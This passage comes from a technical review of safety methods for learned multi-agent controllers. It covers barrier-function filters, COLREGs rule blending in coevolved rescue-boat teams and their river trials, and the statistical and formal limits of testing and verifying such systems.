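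The proof applies to a function that meets the barrier condition everywhere, and training doesn't establish that a particular network does. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) presents DGPPO, which has the same limitation. During training, DGPPO runs the team once with some randomness in its actions to improve the policy, and once without randomness to learn the barrier function. The barrier function then influences how the policy changes, so DGPPO is closer to constrained learning than to a filter that checks each action.

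Guo and colleagues used DGPPO as a baseline and reported that it could not keep agents safe early in training. DGPPO and the other learned baselines also failed to stay safe when the researchers added agents to teams that had trained with three.

### Constraint manifolds

Guo and colleagues' own filter uses a formula instead of a learned function. They write each limit the other way round, so that h ≤ 0 means safe, and add a slack variable μ that measures the remaining margin:

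h + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The states and margins that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and every point on it is safe. The filter keeps the agent on this surface by cancelling any drift away from it, pulling the agent back if rounding errors move it off, and allowing only the part of the proposed action that runs along the surface. This takes one matrix calculation per step, whereas the usual barrier filter solves an optimisation problem. The researchers estimate that this cuts training from 137 hours to 9.

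Above the filter, a learned policy gives each agent a new nearby target every eight steps. The team learns to coordinate through this policy, while the filter stays fixed. Guo and colleagues compared the full system with a simple controller that drives each agent straight towards its goal, with and without the filter. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and also reached their goals.

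| Task | Goal-tracking only | Goal-tracking with filter | Learned targets with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Assigned goals, steering like a bicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones, simplified flight | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
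| Drones, realistic flight | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

The first column shows how unsafe agents are when they pursue their goals and ignore each other. Their controller was not trained, so the column doesn't show the result of training on mission success, which might have taught a team some avoidance. The second column is closer to what a harbour would get by adding a filter to a team that had never learned to avoid other vessels. Safety improves greatly, but many agents get stuck, and in the bicycle task fewer succeed than without the filter.

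The remaining violations have known causes. The proof assumes continuous time, but the simulation runs in discrete steps. Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours and estimates their movements from what it can observe. Sometimes more than two limits apply at once. The proof also requires every agent to use the filter. Even the 99.8 per cent in the first task would be a problem in a harbour. With three boats per mission and twenty missions a day, there would be a violation roughly every ten to twenty days.

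### Learning to avoid deadlock

A filter demands safety and not progress, so two boats that meet nose to nose in a channel can satisfy it by stopping for good. Amir, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoDe*, address this by learning extra constraints. They keep an ordinary hand-designed controller, with its objective and its safety limits, and a learned policy adds one more limit at each step:

distance between u and a ≤ b

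Here u is the action the controller chooses, a is the action the policy suggests, and b is how far u may depart from a. The policy mostly determines the action when b is small, but the controller has more freedom as b grows, until the choice is its own. If this learned limit conflicts with a hand-designed safety limit, the safety limit takes precedence, so the team's safety depends on how good the hand-designed limits are.

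In a simulated narrow corridor, two teams of robots had to swap ends. ReCoDe earned an average reward of 0.55 per step, compared with 0.43 for the hand-designed controller alone and 0.45 for a learned policy behind a filter with the same safety limits. Reinforcement learning alone, without the controller or the filter, scored −4.50. Its collision penalties during training averaged 9.4, compared with 0.0001 for ReCoDe. In a second task, where the robots had to stay within communication range of one another, ReCoDe scored only slightly higher than the filtered policy, 0.40 to 0.38.

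Amir and colleagues then tested six real robots in a corridor 90 centimetres wide. With the hand-designed controller, the robots deadlocked in every run, typically when the teams met near the middle. With the learned limits, all six consistently got through without breaking the safety margins. The researchers believe that the policy controls the robots in crowded places and the controller does so when the way is clear. Their data support this only weakly, as the correlation between b and the number of nearby robots was −0.03.

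### Training with and without the filter

The learned parts of ReCoDe and of Guo and colleagues' system were trained with the safety limits in force. If a harbour bought a team trained only on rescues and added a filter afterwards, the team's policies would have been trained without one. Such a policy may keep outputting an unsafe action while the filter keeps correcting it, making the vehicle jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

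Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both this problem and its opposite. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight whose outermost parts lay just outside the permitted area, so the task conflicted with the constraints. Some drones learned without a filter. Others learned with one, always started from safe positions, and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made. The highest possible return was 250.

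| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no drone broke a constraint in testing. Drones trained without the filter earned a lower return when it was added, partly because they could no longer gain reward by crossing the boundary. They performed about 7 per cent worse than drones trained with the filter, and their control inputs changed more than twice as fast. Training with a small penalty for violations, but no filter, removed most of the difference. The difference was larger on a real drone, where the return was 316 out of 375 after training with the filter and 264 after training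 with neither filter nor penalty.

The third row shows how much a policy can come to depend on the filter. The drone scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. A heavier penalty for corrections restored the average return, but results then varied widely between tests. Every kind of drone broke constraints once the filter was off.

An agent can depend on a safety filter without performing worse, as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a single agent and a perfect filter, which changes an action only when that action would lead to a state from which the agent can't be sure of staying safe. Everything the agent does under such a filter is safe, so no policy can get a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter leaves that policy's actions unchanged, so the agent can still learn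 it. The best possible return under the filter is therefore the same as in a search among only safe policies, provided the agent starts in a safe state and keeps the same filter after training.

Oh and colleagues tested such filters on a simulated car. One filter checked each proposed action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it allowed no violations in any training run. A learned filter allowed some. They also trained a car with no filter and no safety cost, but ended the episode at the first violation, so that the car lost all later reward. This car learned some incidental compliance, as its violations became rarer during training, but in one of the two tasks it committed more than a car using any other method.

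*FAITH* (2026) applies the same approach to a reward that, like a fitness function based only on mission success, has no safety term. The policy trains through a learned filter. Because that filter only approximates a perfect one, the method's safety proof does not cover the finished controller.

Coevolution could use a filter in the same way, by running every simulated mission with it switched on. Selection would then favour boats that work well under the filter, but not necessarily ones that steer safely without it. If a correction takes no time, a network that steers at a teammate makes as many rescues as one that steers round it, so mutation can gradually destroy the ability to steer clear. Boats that had lost this ability would be dangerous if the filter failed.

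Subtracting the corrections from G would create selection pressure to preserve that ability. But difference fitness computed from the recorded mission could penalize the wrong boat. If boat A cuts across boat B and the filter makes B swerve, the correction counts against B, not A.

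## Blending evolved behaviour with prescribed rules: the marine rescue trials

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a rescue team doesn't need to discover right-of-way rules through evolution, because people have already written them down. They evolve only how the boats divide the swimmers among themselves, which is hard to write by hand. Separate hand-written programs on each boat supply the rules, and at every step the boat's software combines them with the evolved network's output. On the river, a barrier filter could then override the result.

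### What the COLREGs require

The International Maritime Organization adopted the COLREGs in 1972, and they came into force in 1977, according to its *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. The rules that matter most for the rescue boats, Rules 13 to 17 in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, cover two vessels in sight of each other. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes. Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead. The vessel that gives way must act early and substantially, while the other holds its course and speed unless the first is clearly failing to act.

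A programmer can turn these five rules into code fairly directly, because they depend mostly on positions, headings and speeds. Other rules need more judgement. For instance, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic, wind, current and the vessel's stopping distance. The COLREGs program available for the boats' software is meant to implement only Rules 13 to 17 and is not claimed to be fully compliant.

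The rules also cover manoeuvring around only one other vessel. When three boats converge on one swimmer, a turn that is correct for one neighbour may point straight at another. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of unmanned surface vehicles (USVs), gives this gap in the rules as one reason why vessels that follow them can still end up close to a collision. Paine also co-wrote the rescue study.

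Regulators also seem to think that autonomous vessels should follow the existing rules. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* announces a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, in effect from 1 July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* explains that the code incorporates the COLREGs by reference. The code doesn't yet contain specific standards for interpreting sound signals and radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems can't do. The evolved network's 16 inputs don't include these signals either, so it wouldn't respond to a ferry's warning horn.

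Designers must still decide when each rule applies. Researchers at MIT are developing a COLREGs program that would let a cooperating team always follow the head-on rule but suspend the duty to hold course while travelling in formation. A harbour that buys boats "with the COLREGs built in" therefore needs to ask which rules the boats follow and which vessels they follow them with.

### How the boats weigh rescues against rules

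The boats' software, MOOS-IvP, is an open-source system for marine vehicles. It runs several programs at once, called behaviours, each of which rates the possible combinations of heading and speed. Gonzalez and colleagues use a coevolved rescue behaviour, a COLREGs behaviour and a stay-in-bounds behaviour. The software picks the combination with the highest weighted sum:

total = w₁ × rescue rating + w₂ × COLREGs rating + w₃ × stay-in-bounds rating

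The designer sets the weights, but the COLREGs behaviour's weight also depends on the distance to the other vessel. In Paine and colleagues' experiments, it was zero beyond 30 metres and reached its full value at 20 metres. A manoeuvre that would lead to a pass closer than 10 metres got the same rating as a collision.

Suppose a ferry is crossing from a boat's starboard side, so the boat must give way, and a swimmer is in the water beyond the ferry. The boat can cross ahead of the ferry or pass behind it. In this invented example, the rescue behaviour has a weight of 0.6, the COLREGs behaviour has a weight of 0.4, and the boundary is too far away to matter.

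| Swimmer's position | Manoeuvre | Rescue rating | COLREGs rating | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far beyond the ferry | Cut across the bow | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Far beyond the ferry | Pass behind | 80 | 100 | 88 |
| Just past the bow | Cut across the bow | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Just past the bow | Pass behind | 30 | 100 | 58 |

The boat gives way to the ferry when the detour is short compared with the whole trip, but cuts across when the swimmer is close to the ferry's bow, even though the weights and the ferry are the same in both cases. A tester who saw only the first case might conclude that the boat obeys the crossing rule.

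Raising the COLREGs weight above 0.44 makes the boat give way in this example. But if the ferry were farther away and the two manoeuvres differed by only 20 points on the COLREGs rating, the weight would have to be above 0.78. The weighted sum therefore has the same weakness as a fixed penalty.

It can also choose an action between the two. If a slight turn that still passed ahead of the ferry had a rescue rating of 80 and a COLREGs rating of 50, its weighted sum would be 68, the highest of the three when the swimmer is just past the bow. But the COLREGs require any change of course to be large enough, if circumstances allow, to be readily apparent to the other vessel, and the ferry's captain might well miss a slight turn.

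Paine and colleagues report that the best weights are hard to determine in complex situations, and that the result sometimes "does not adequately prioritize safety". Partly for this reason, they add a filter after the weighted sum, and this filter doesn't weigh anything against the rescue.

### Training with the rules on or off

Gonzalez and colleagues used the same weights to blend rescue behaviour and rules in training and deployment for the teams that went on the river. Every simulated boat therefore steered by that blend during training, though fitness still came only from rescues. They trained a separate team, used only in simulation, with the COLREGs behaviour switched off and added it afterwards.

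When the rules are active during evolution, selection favours rescue behaviour that works well alongside them. If a network keeps steering the boat to cut across traffic and the COLREGs behaviour keeps turning it away, the boat wastes time and rescues fewer swimmers. All the teammates also share one convention from the start, so a team is less likely to learn to pass by turning to port.

The drawback, according to Gonzalez and colleagues, is that the rules can hide differences between networks. Two networks may output very different manoeuvres that the COLREGs behaviour turns into almost the same track, so selection has little basis for choosing the better one. As with a filter used during training, the networks may also lose their own tendency to steer clear, which would matter if someone later lowered the rule weight.

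If the rules are off during training, the evolved network controls the boat completely and can learn aggressive rescues, but it isn't trained with the rules blended in. Suppose such a team has learned to pass to port. When it meets a ferry, it may still turn to port if the rules have a small weight and will turn to starboard if they have a larger one, but neither mixture was tested in training.

### The river trials

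Over its 30,000 simulated training missions, the four-boat team improved from about 7 rescues out of 20 to 17. The eight-boat team learned to rescue all 40 of its swimmers within 10,000 missions. On the river, Gonzalez and colleagues compared each team with boats running a rescue behaviour they had designed by hand. Both kinds of team had the COLREGs behaviour, the stay-in-bounds behaviour and the filter, and faced the same arrangement of swimmers in each trial.

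Three trials used eight boats and two used four. Each four-boat trial had one run without an outside vessel and one with a boat whose human driver deliberately broke right-of-way rules and tried to block the rescuers. Training had included no such vessel. Each cell in the table gives the coevolved team's number first and the hand-designed team's second.

| Trial | Rescued in 300 s | Seconds to last rescue | Close encounters (under 8 m) | Near misses (under 4 m) | Boats out of bounds |
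|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 boats, trial 1 | 38 / 40 | 475 / 244 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| 8 boats, trial 2 | 36 / 39 | 593 / 390 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
| 8 boats, trial 3 | 37 / 36 | 442 / 346 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| 4 boats, trial 1 | 19 / 17 | 306 / 357 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 boats, trial 1, obstructed | 18 / 20 | 340 / 225 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 boats, trial 2 | 19 / 20 | 307 / 248 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
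| 4 boats, trial 2, obstructed | 17 / 19 | 370 / 385 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Gonzalez and colleagues report that the boats avoided collisions. Some runs have a near miss but no close encounter, so the close encounters apparently include only passes between four and eight metres. Adding the near misses and close encounters gives 21 passes within eight metres for the coevolved teams and 30 for the hand-designed ones. Six of the seven coevolved runs had at least one such pass.

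The researchers conclude that the rules and the filter worked about equally well with either rescue behaviour. The numbers are consistent with that, but they show little about what the evolved networks had learned. If the rules and the filter were mostly responsible for these results, a team that had learned no caution might have produced similar ones.

The coevolved teams had three near misses in total, compared with eight for the hand-designed teams. This difference could be due to chance, because if each of the 11 near misses had been equally likely to happen to either kind of team, the coevolved teams would have had three or fewer about 11 per cent of the time. The coevolved teams did better only with eight boats. With four, they had two near misses and the hand-designed teams had none.

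### Boats outside the operating area

With eight boats, the coevolved teams sent a boat out of bounds 11 times out of a possible 24, compared with six for the hand-designed teams. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum of the behaviours, in which rescuing can outweigh staying in bounds near the edge, so the boat turns too widely. They suggest giving staying in bounds a higher weight.

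A higher weight may not be enough, depending on how they configured the behaviour. Benjamin's *The OpRegionV24 Behavior* describes a version with three nested boundaries. The inner one marks the intended operating area. A boat that crosses it gets no correction until it also crosses the middle boundary, which might be five metres further out. The behaviour then starts to rate headings and speeds, and it stops the boat beyond the outer boundary.

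If the river boats used this version, no weight could have prevented the first crossing, because the behaviour produced no preference that a weight could multiply. The designer would have to move the middle boundary far enough inside the real limit to give the boat room to turn. Stopping a boat at the outer boundary may also fail to protect a shipping lane, since the current may carry the boat into it.

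### How boats got inside the filter's limit

The filter was meant to keep boats 13 metres apart, but boats from both kinds of team came within eight metres of another vessel. Gonzalez and colleagues do not explain the individual encounters. One possible cause is river currents, which their model left out, and Paine and colleagues' account of a similar filter suggests several others.

That filter assumes that every other vessel will do the worst thing it can, which should make it cautious, but it also assumes that a boat can change its speed instantly. If the river filter reacted as strongly as Paine and colleagues' filter, it would have intervened between two boats meeting head-on, each at 1.7 metres per second, only when they were about four metres outside the limit. They would cover those four metres in a little over a second, which may not be long enough for a real boat to slow down or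 turn.

When no thrust and rudder setting satisfies every limit, Paine and colleagues' filter loosens only the conflicting limits, by as little as possible, and pushes hard to restore the required distance. These conflicts are more common in a crowded mission. If eight boats stay 13 metres apart, each has a circle with a radius of 6.5 metres to itself, and together the circles would cover about 18 per cent of the 100-by-60-metre rescue area. All eight can fit, but they have less room when several head for swimmers in the same corner.

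The obstructing boat could also have broken the filter's assumptions. The guarantee holds only if each boat can move away at least as fast as the other vessel approaches, and a determined human driver in a quicker boat could prevent that. This can't explain the eight-boat encounters, because the obstructing boat took part only in the four-boat runs.

Gonzalez and colleagues left the filter on in every river run because a collision could have ended the testing, so nobody knows how often it prevented one. Paine and colleagues compared runs with and without the filter in simulation, using hand-written behaviours. Four boats started on the edge of a 64-metre circle and crossed to the other side at the same time, at speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second. In these tests, a pass within 10 metres counted as a near miss and a pass within 3 metres as a collision. The filter's limit was 15 metres.

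| Safety measures | Near misses per 100,000 encounters | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs behaviour only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter eliminated the recorded collisions, and combining it with the COLREGs behaviour produced far fewer near misses than either measure alone. The COLREGs behaviour also made boats slow down and let others pass, so their routes were much shorter than with the filter alone. These results support the layered design that Gonzalez and colleagues chose.

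The simulated results don't predict how well the design would work on a river, though. At 13 near misses per 100,000 encounters, it would take about 160,000 encounters to produce the 21 close passes that the coevolved teams had in seven runs. The simulated wind and waves moved the boats at most 0.02 metres per second, and a real current can be many times stronger. The simulated boats also had fixed destinations, whereas rescue boats keep changing course as swimmers are picked up.

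Paine and colleagues tested their system on the water with three different unmanned vessels and a human driver who tried to go straight across and did not always follow the rules. The unmanned boats avoided him and one another during about an hour of trials. In some of these trials, only the filter was active. The researchers report no trials on the water with the filter off.

### Whether difference fitness kept the boats apart

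Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the coevolved boats avoided one another partly because difference fitness gives no credit for duplicate visits to a swimmer. Boats that spread out to avoid duplication meet less often and so need the COLREGs behaviour and the filter less, which would be a form of incidental compliance.

The mechanism is plausible, but the river data support it only weakly. As evidence of efficiency, the researchers point out that the coevolved eight-boat teams travelled a total of 6,948 metres over the three trials, compared with 8,672 metres for the hand-designed teams. But the coevolved teams took longer to reach the last swimmer in every trial, and a team that divides up the work more efficiently would normally finish sooner.

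Slower boats would explain both results. If the distances were measured up to the last rescue, the coevolved boats averaged between 0.45 and 0.63 metres per second, and the hand-designed ones between 0.84 and 1.39. Some of the coevolved boats may have moved slowly, waited for others to pass, or stopped after leaving the operating area. Any of these could reduce encounters even if the boats had not learned to divide the swimmers well among themselves.

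The explanation fits the four-boat runs even less well. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the coevolved team's fewer close encounters in those runs to the same efficiency, but the team travelled 5,010 metres in total across the four runs, slightly more than the hand-designed team's 4,957.

Comparing an evolved team with a hand-designed one can't isolate the effect of difference fitness, because the teams differ in many other ways. A better test would train some teams on difference fitness and others on plain team fitness, with everything else the same, and count close passes with the rules and filter off. It would also need to vary where the swimmers are. If a capsized ferry leaves 40 people close together, boats can crowd together and still earn full credit by reaching different people.

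### Turning the rule weight up in simulation

In the simulation study, a four-boat team trained for 100,000 missions with the COLREGs behaviour off. The fitness function rewarded rescues and added a bonus for any time left over if the team rescued everyone within 300 seconds. It did not score near misses, and the time bonus further encouraged shortcuts.

Gonzalez and colleagues then put the team among eight other vessels travelling between random points. These vessels followed the COLREGs, so they caused congestion but did not try to block anyone. The team had never trained in such traffic. The researchers raised the rule weight from zero in steps of 10 per cent, without retraining the networks, and ran 50 missions at each setting. They counted rescues and passes within four metres, and plotted the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

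In this study, the setting with zero rule weight comes closest to a direct test of training for mission success alone, but Gonzalez and colleagues do not state its near-miss rate. They present the results as a graph of the best trade-offs, which would omit the zero-weight setting if another setting produced at least as many rescues with fewer near misses. A table of rescues and near misses at every weight would have been more useful to a harbour, and the researchers must have had the data to make one.

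In the reported trials, for any result the hand-designed team could achieve throughout the mission, some rule weight let the coevolved team do better. Separating the rules from the learning therefore did not make the team worse at rescuing people, and in this simulation it made a good combination of rescues and safety possible.

They also report that the coevolved team could rescue more swimmers only by accepting a higher risk of collision. Among its best settings, those with more rescues also had more near misses, a pattern that makes selecting on rescues alone dangerous. Some of this pattern could be noise. Even if two settings were identical, random differences in their averages would make them look like a trade-off about half the time, provided the errors in the two measures were independent.

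With the hand-designed behaviour, one rule weight gave both the most rescues and the fewest near misses by 200 seconds into the mission, and again at 300 seconds. Gonzalez and colleagues see this as a limitation because it leaves the operator no meaningful choice. An operator who had to stay below a fixed near-miss rate might not mind, as long as that one setting met the limit. A choice of weights is valuable only if the operator would accept some of the riskier options.

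### Breaking a rule to save a life

Gonzalez and colleagues want operators to be able to accept those options. They suggest that a cautious team running out of time could shift its weights and take a higher risk of collision to save more swimmers. The argument for this is that the COLREGs exist mainly to protect people, and a boat that obeys them by waiting for an empty barge to pass while someone drowns defeats that purpose.

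Suppose that cutting across a ferry's bow raises a swimmer's chance of survival by five percentage points but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision that would kill two people on average. The manoeuvre would then save an average of 0.05 lives and lose 0.002, so most people would want the boat to break the rule. These numbers are invented, but a good decision would have to weigh the swimmer's improved chance of survival against the likelihood and severity of a collision.

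A rule weight does not account for how urgent a rescue is or whom it endangers. The rescue count gives one point each for a child who is going under and an adult in a life jacket who could wait ten minutes. Lowering the weight makes the boat more likely to cut across traffic for either of them, whether in front of a barge or a full ferry. It also puts the extra risk on passengers who had no say in the decision.

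The law limits rescuers' freedom to depart from navigation rules. The COLREGs allow a departure when special circumstances make it necessary to avoid immediate danger, and a rescuer could argue that a drowning swimmer qualifies. But on US inland waters, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, vessels displaying the flashing light for public safety work, including search and rescue, must still obey the rules and must not presume that the emergency gives them right of way. Other captains assume that everyone is following the same rules, and they can't see that a rescue boat's weights have changed.

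The weight on the COLREGs behaviour affects both which vessel yields and how much room the boats leave. In the simulation, Gonzalez and colleagues measured its effect by counting passes within four metres. An operator who lowers the weight so that a boat need not give way may also let it pass closer. Separate weights for right of way and distance would help, as long as the filter still enforced a minimum distance. A boat could then cut in front of a barge when a life depended on it and still leave enough room, provided the filter held its limit better than it did on the river.

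## What testing and verification can establish

Testers can count safety violations even if nobody counted them during training. For example, a harbour can test a team of rescue boats trained only to complete rescues in the same way as any other team, by running missions and measuring how close the boats come to other vessels. How far the harbour can then rely on the boats depends on how many missions it ran and how closely they resembled the ones the boats will face.

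### What a clean record shows

Suppose a team has the same unknown probability p of a violation in every mission, and the missions are independent. The chance of n clean missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean missions can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

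p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm from medical treatments, recommends this bound for samples larger than 30. It also warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is harmless.

| Highest acceptable violation rate | Clean missions needed | Time at twenty missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
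| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 410 years |

If the team commits one violation during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the tester needs about 4.7 million missions to support a claim that the violation rate is at most one in a million.

In each of Colby and colleagues' flight-control experiments, none of the 125 training runs settled on a team that broke the separation limit. Up to about 3/125, or 2.4 per cent, of training runs could still produce such a team. This bound applies to training runs, not missions. If every finished team committed a violation in 1 per cent of its missions, and each flew a single test mission, all 125 tests would be clean 28 per cent of the time. A harbour that buys one team needs that team's violation rate per mission, and measuring it takes many missions by the same team.

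Those missions must also be separate from the ones used to choose the team. Suppose ten teams each commit a violation in 10 per cent of their missions, and the designer tries each team on 20 missions. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one team commits no violations, and the designer will pick that one. Its 20 clean missions are no evidence that it is safer than the others.

The medical guide also covers how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In an earlier example, a simulator that checked for overlap once a second missed about two-thirds of fast head-on collisions. With that simulator, n clean missions would support a bound no tighter than 9/n for those collisions.

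### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the classic argument about the limits of testing. In its example, a system such as an aircraft's flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

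Testing would still take too long if designers fixed faults and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. A designer who retrains a team after each violation also has to restart the count of clean missions, because the earlier version's missions don't support a bound on the new version's violation rate.

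A harbour may not need such a low rate. For five-minute missions, one violation in a million missions is about one in 80,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate reliability". Simulation can also run faster than real time. If each simulated mission took one second on one processor, 3 million would take 35 days. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can in theory measure extremely low failure rates for a slow system by running it very quickly, but they don't expect this to work for real-time control. They also point out that testers have to determine whether each result is correct. A simulator can easily check separation, but right of way often takes more judgement.

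Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more positive. It argues that quantifying reliability is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For rescue boats, a limit of one violation per thousand missions is testable on the water, but testing a limit of one in a million would have to rely largely on simulation.

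A designer might add a safety filter to reach a lower failure rate, but the filter's failure rate can be multiplied by the policies' rate only if their failures are independent. If the evolved policies fail in one mission in a thousand and the filter fails one time in a thousand, the combined rate would then be one in a million. On a boat, however, a wrong GPS position could cause both to fail. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to assuming independence in programs with several separately written versions, arguing that experiments can't establish it at such low failure rates.

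In Paine and colleagues' simulations, boats with both the COLREGs behaviour and the filter had 13 near misses per 100,000 encounters. Multiplying the near-miss rates for boats with only one of the two, which assumes that the protections fail independently, predicts fewer than 2. A likely reason for the difference is that a few encounters were hard for both protections, while most were easy for either.

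### Searching for failures

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures because most missions are easy. Testers can instead search for difficult cases, for example by using cooperative coevolution. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a simulated self-driving car. Each test combined a traffic scene from one population with a change from another, such as adding a pedestrian or replacing sunshine with rain.

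There is often no single correct way to drive through a scene, so the researchers used metamorphic relations, which state how a system's output should respond when its input changes. For example, a program that calculates sin(x) should give the same answer for x and x + 2π, and a tester can check this without knowing the right answer. A relation for a car might be that it should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

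The researchers ran each test on two versions of the driving system InterFuser, the original and one retrained on additional data. A test scored highly if one version broke the relation by much more than the other, so the search targeted behaviour that retraining had made better or worse. Each scene and each change received the score of its highest-scoring pairing, which suits a tester who wants the worst case.

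The researchers ran each search ten times, with up to 500 simulations per run. On average, the tests that coevolution found produced a difference of 1.55 between the two versions, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with one population. When the requirements for severity and variety were moderate, coevolution found almost twice as many distinct tests as either alternative. The ordinary algorithm did better only when the tests had to be very different from one another and mild differences in behaviour were enough. In one test that coevolution found, a pedestrian stood on a crossing in the rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one drove past the pedestrian at close range.

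A search for large differences does not favour realistic scenes, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues penalised tests that were far from about 800 scenes recorded in earlier simulated drives. The penalty alone brought the tests only 7 per cent closer to those recordings. When they also started the search from the recorded scenes, the tests were 47 per cent closer, but the search found about a third fewer distinct tests, and their average severity fell by 35 per cent. A tester therefore has to decide how much realism to give up to find worse failures.

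The study tested a single car rather than a team. For the rescue boats, one population could contain arrangements of swimmers and the other ferry routes, and the search could reward scenarios that bring vessels close together. A test of right of way could use the metamorphic relation that moving a swimmer should not change which vessel gives way. The boats that weigh rescues against rules can violate this relation when the swimmer is just past a ferry's bow. The same method could compare a replacement boat with the one it replaces.

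A search of this kind doesn't measure how often failures happen. The 3/n bound applies to missions drawn at random from the conditions of interest, whereas a search deliberately targets unusual ones. A hundred failures may all come from one situation that would occur in the harbour once a decade. If a search finds no failures, the team may still be unsafe, because the search may not have covered the situations in which it fails.

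### Proofs about networks and teams

A proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases no tester would think of. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole sequences of decisions. These proof methods examine a finished network, so most should also work on an evolved one.

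For a single decision, the designer specifies a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. Verification software then looks for an input in the range that leads to an unsafe output. On a rescue boat, the inputs might be all sensor readings with another vessel close ahead, and the unsafe output might be full speed straight on. The software either finds a counterexample, which the designer can use to correct the network, or shows that none exists.

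Exact answers can take exponentially longer as networks grow, so many tools calculate ranges of possible values instead. Suppose two parts of a network each compute max(0, x), and the network subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always zero. But when x lies between 0 and 1, a tool that tracks each part separately gives both a range of 0 to 1 and their difference a range of −1 to 1. It may then be unable to prove that a safe network is safe. Splitting the range of x in half makes the calculated range half as wide, but each additional input split this way doubles the number of cases. Splitting the range of each of a rescue boat's 16 inputs once would create 65,536 cases.

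Software can also map where a network makes unsafe decisions. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every unsafe input of one benchmark network. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds, but covered only 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region and had an error of 0.06 per cent. A designer could use such a map to see where to retrain the network, though the unmapped part might include the situation that matters most.

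Even if each decision is safe on its own, a sequence of them may lead a boat into a position where it can't avoid a collision. Proving that this never happens requires a model of how the boat moves. The range of possible positions grows with every step, and approximations widen it further, so proofs get harder as missions get longer.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, proved properties of this kind for networks with memory. In one task, a single network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two layers of 16 units, the software proved within 12 seconds that the pole would stay balanced indefinitely. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. The software used a simplified version of the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that version.

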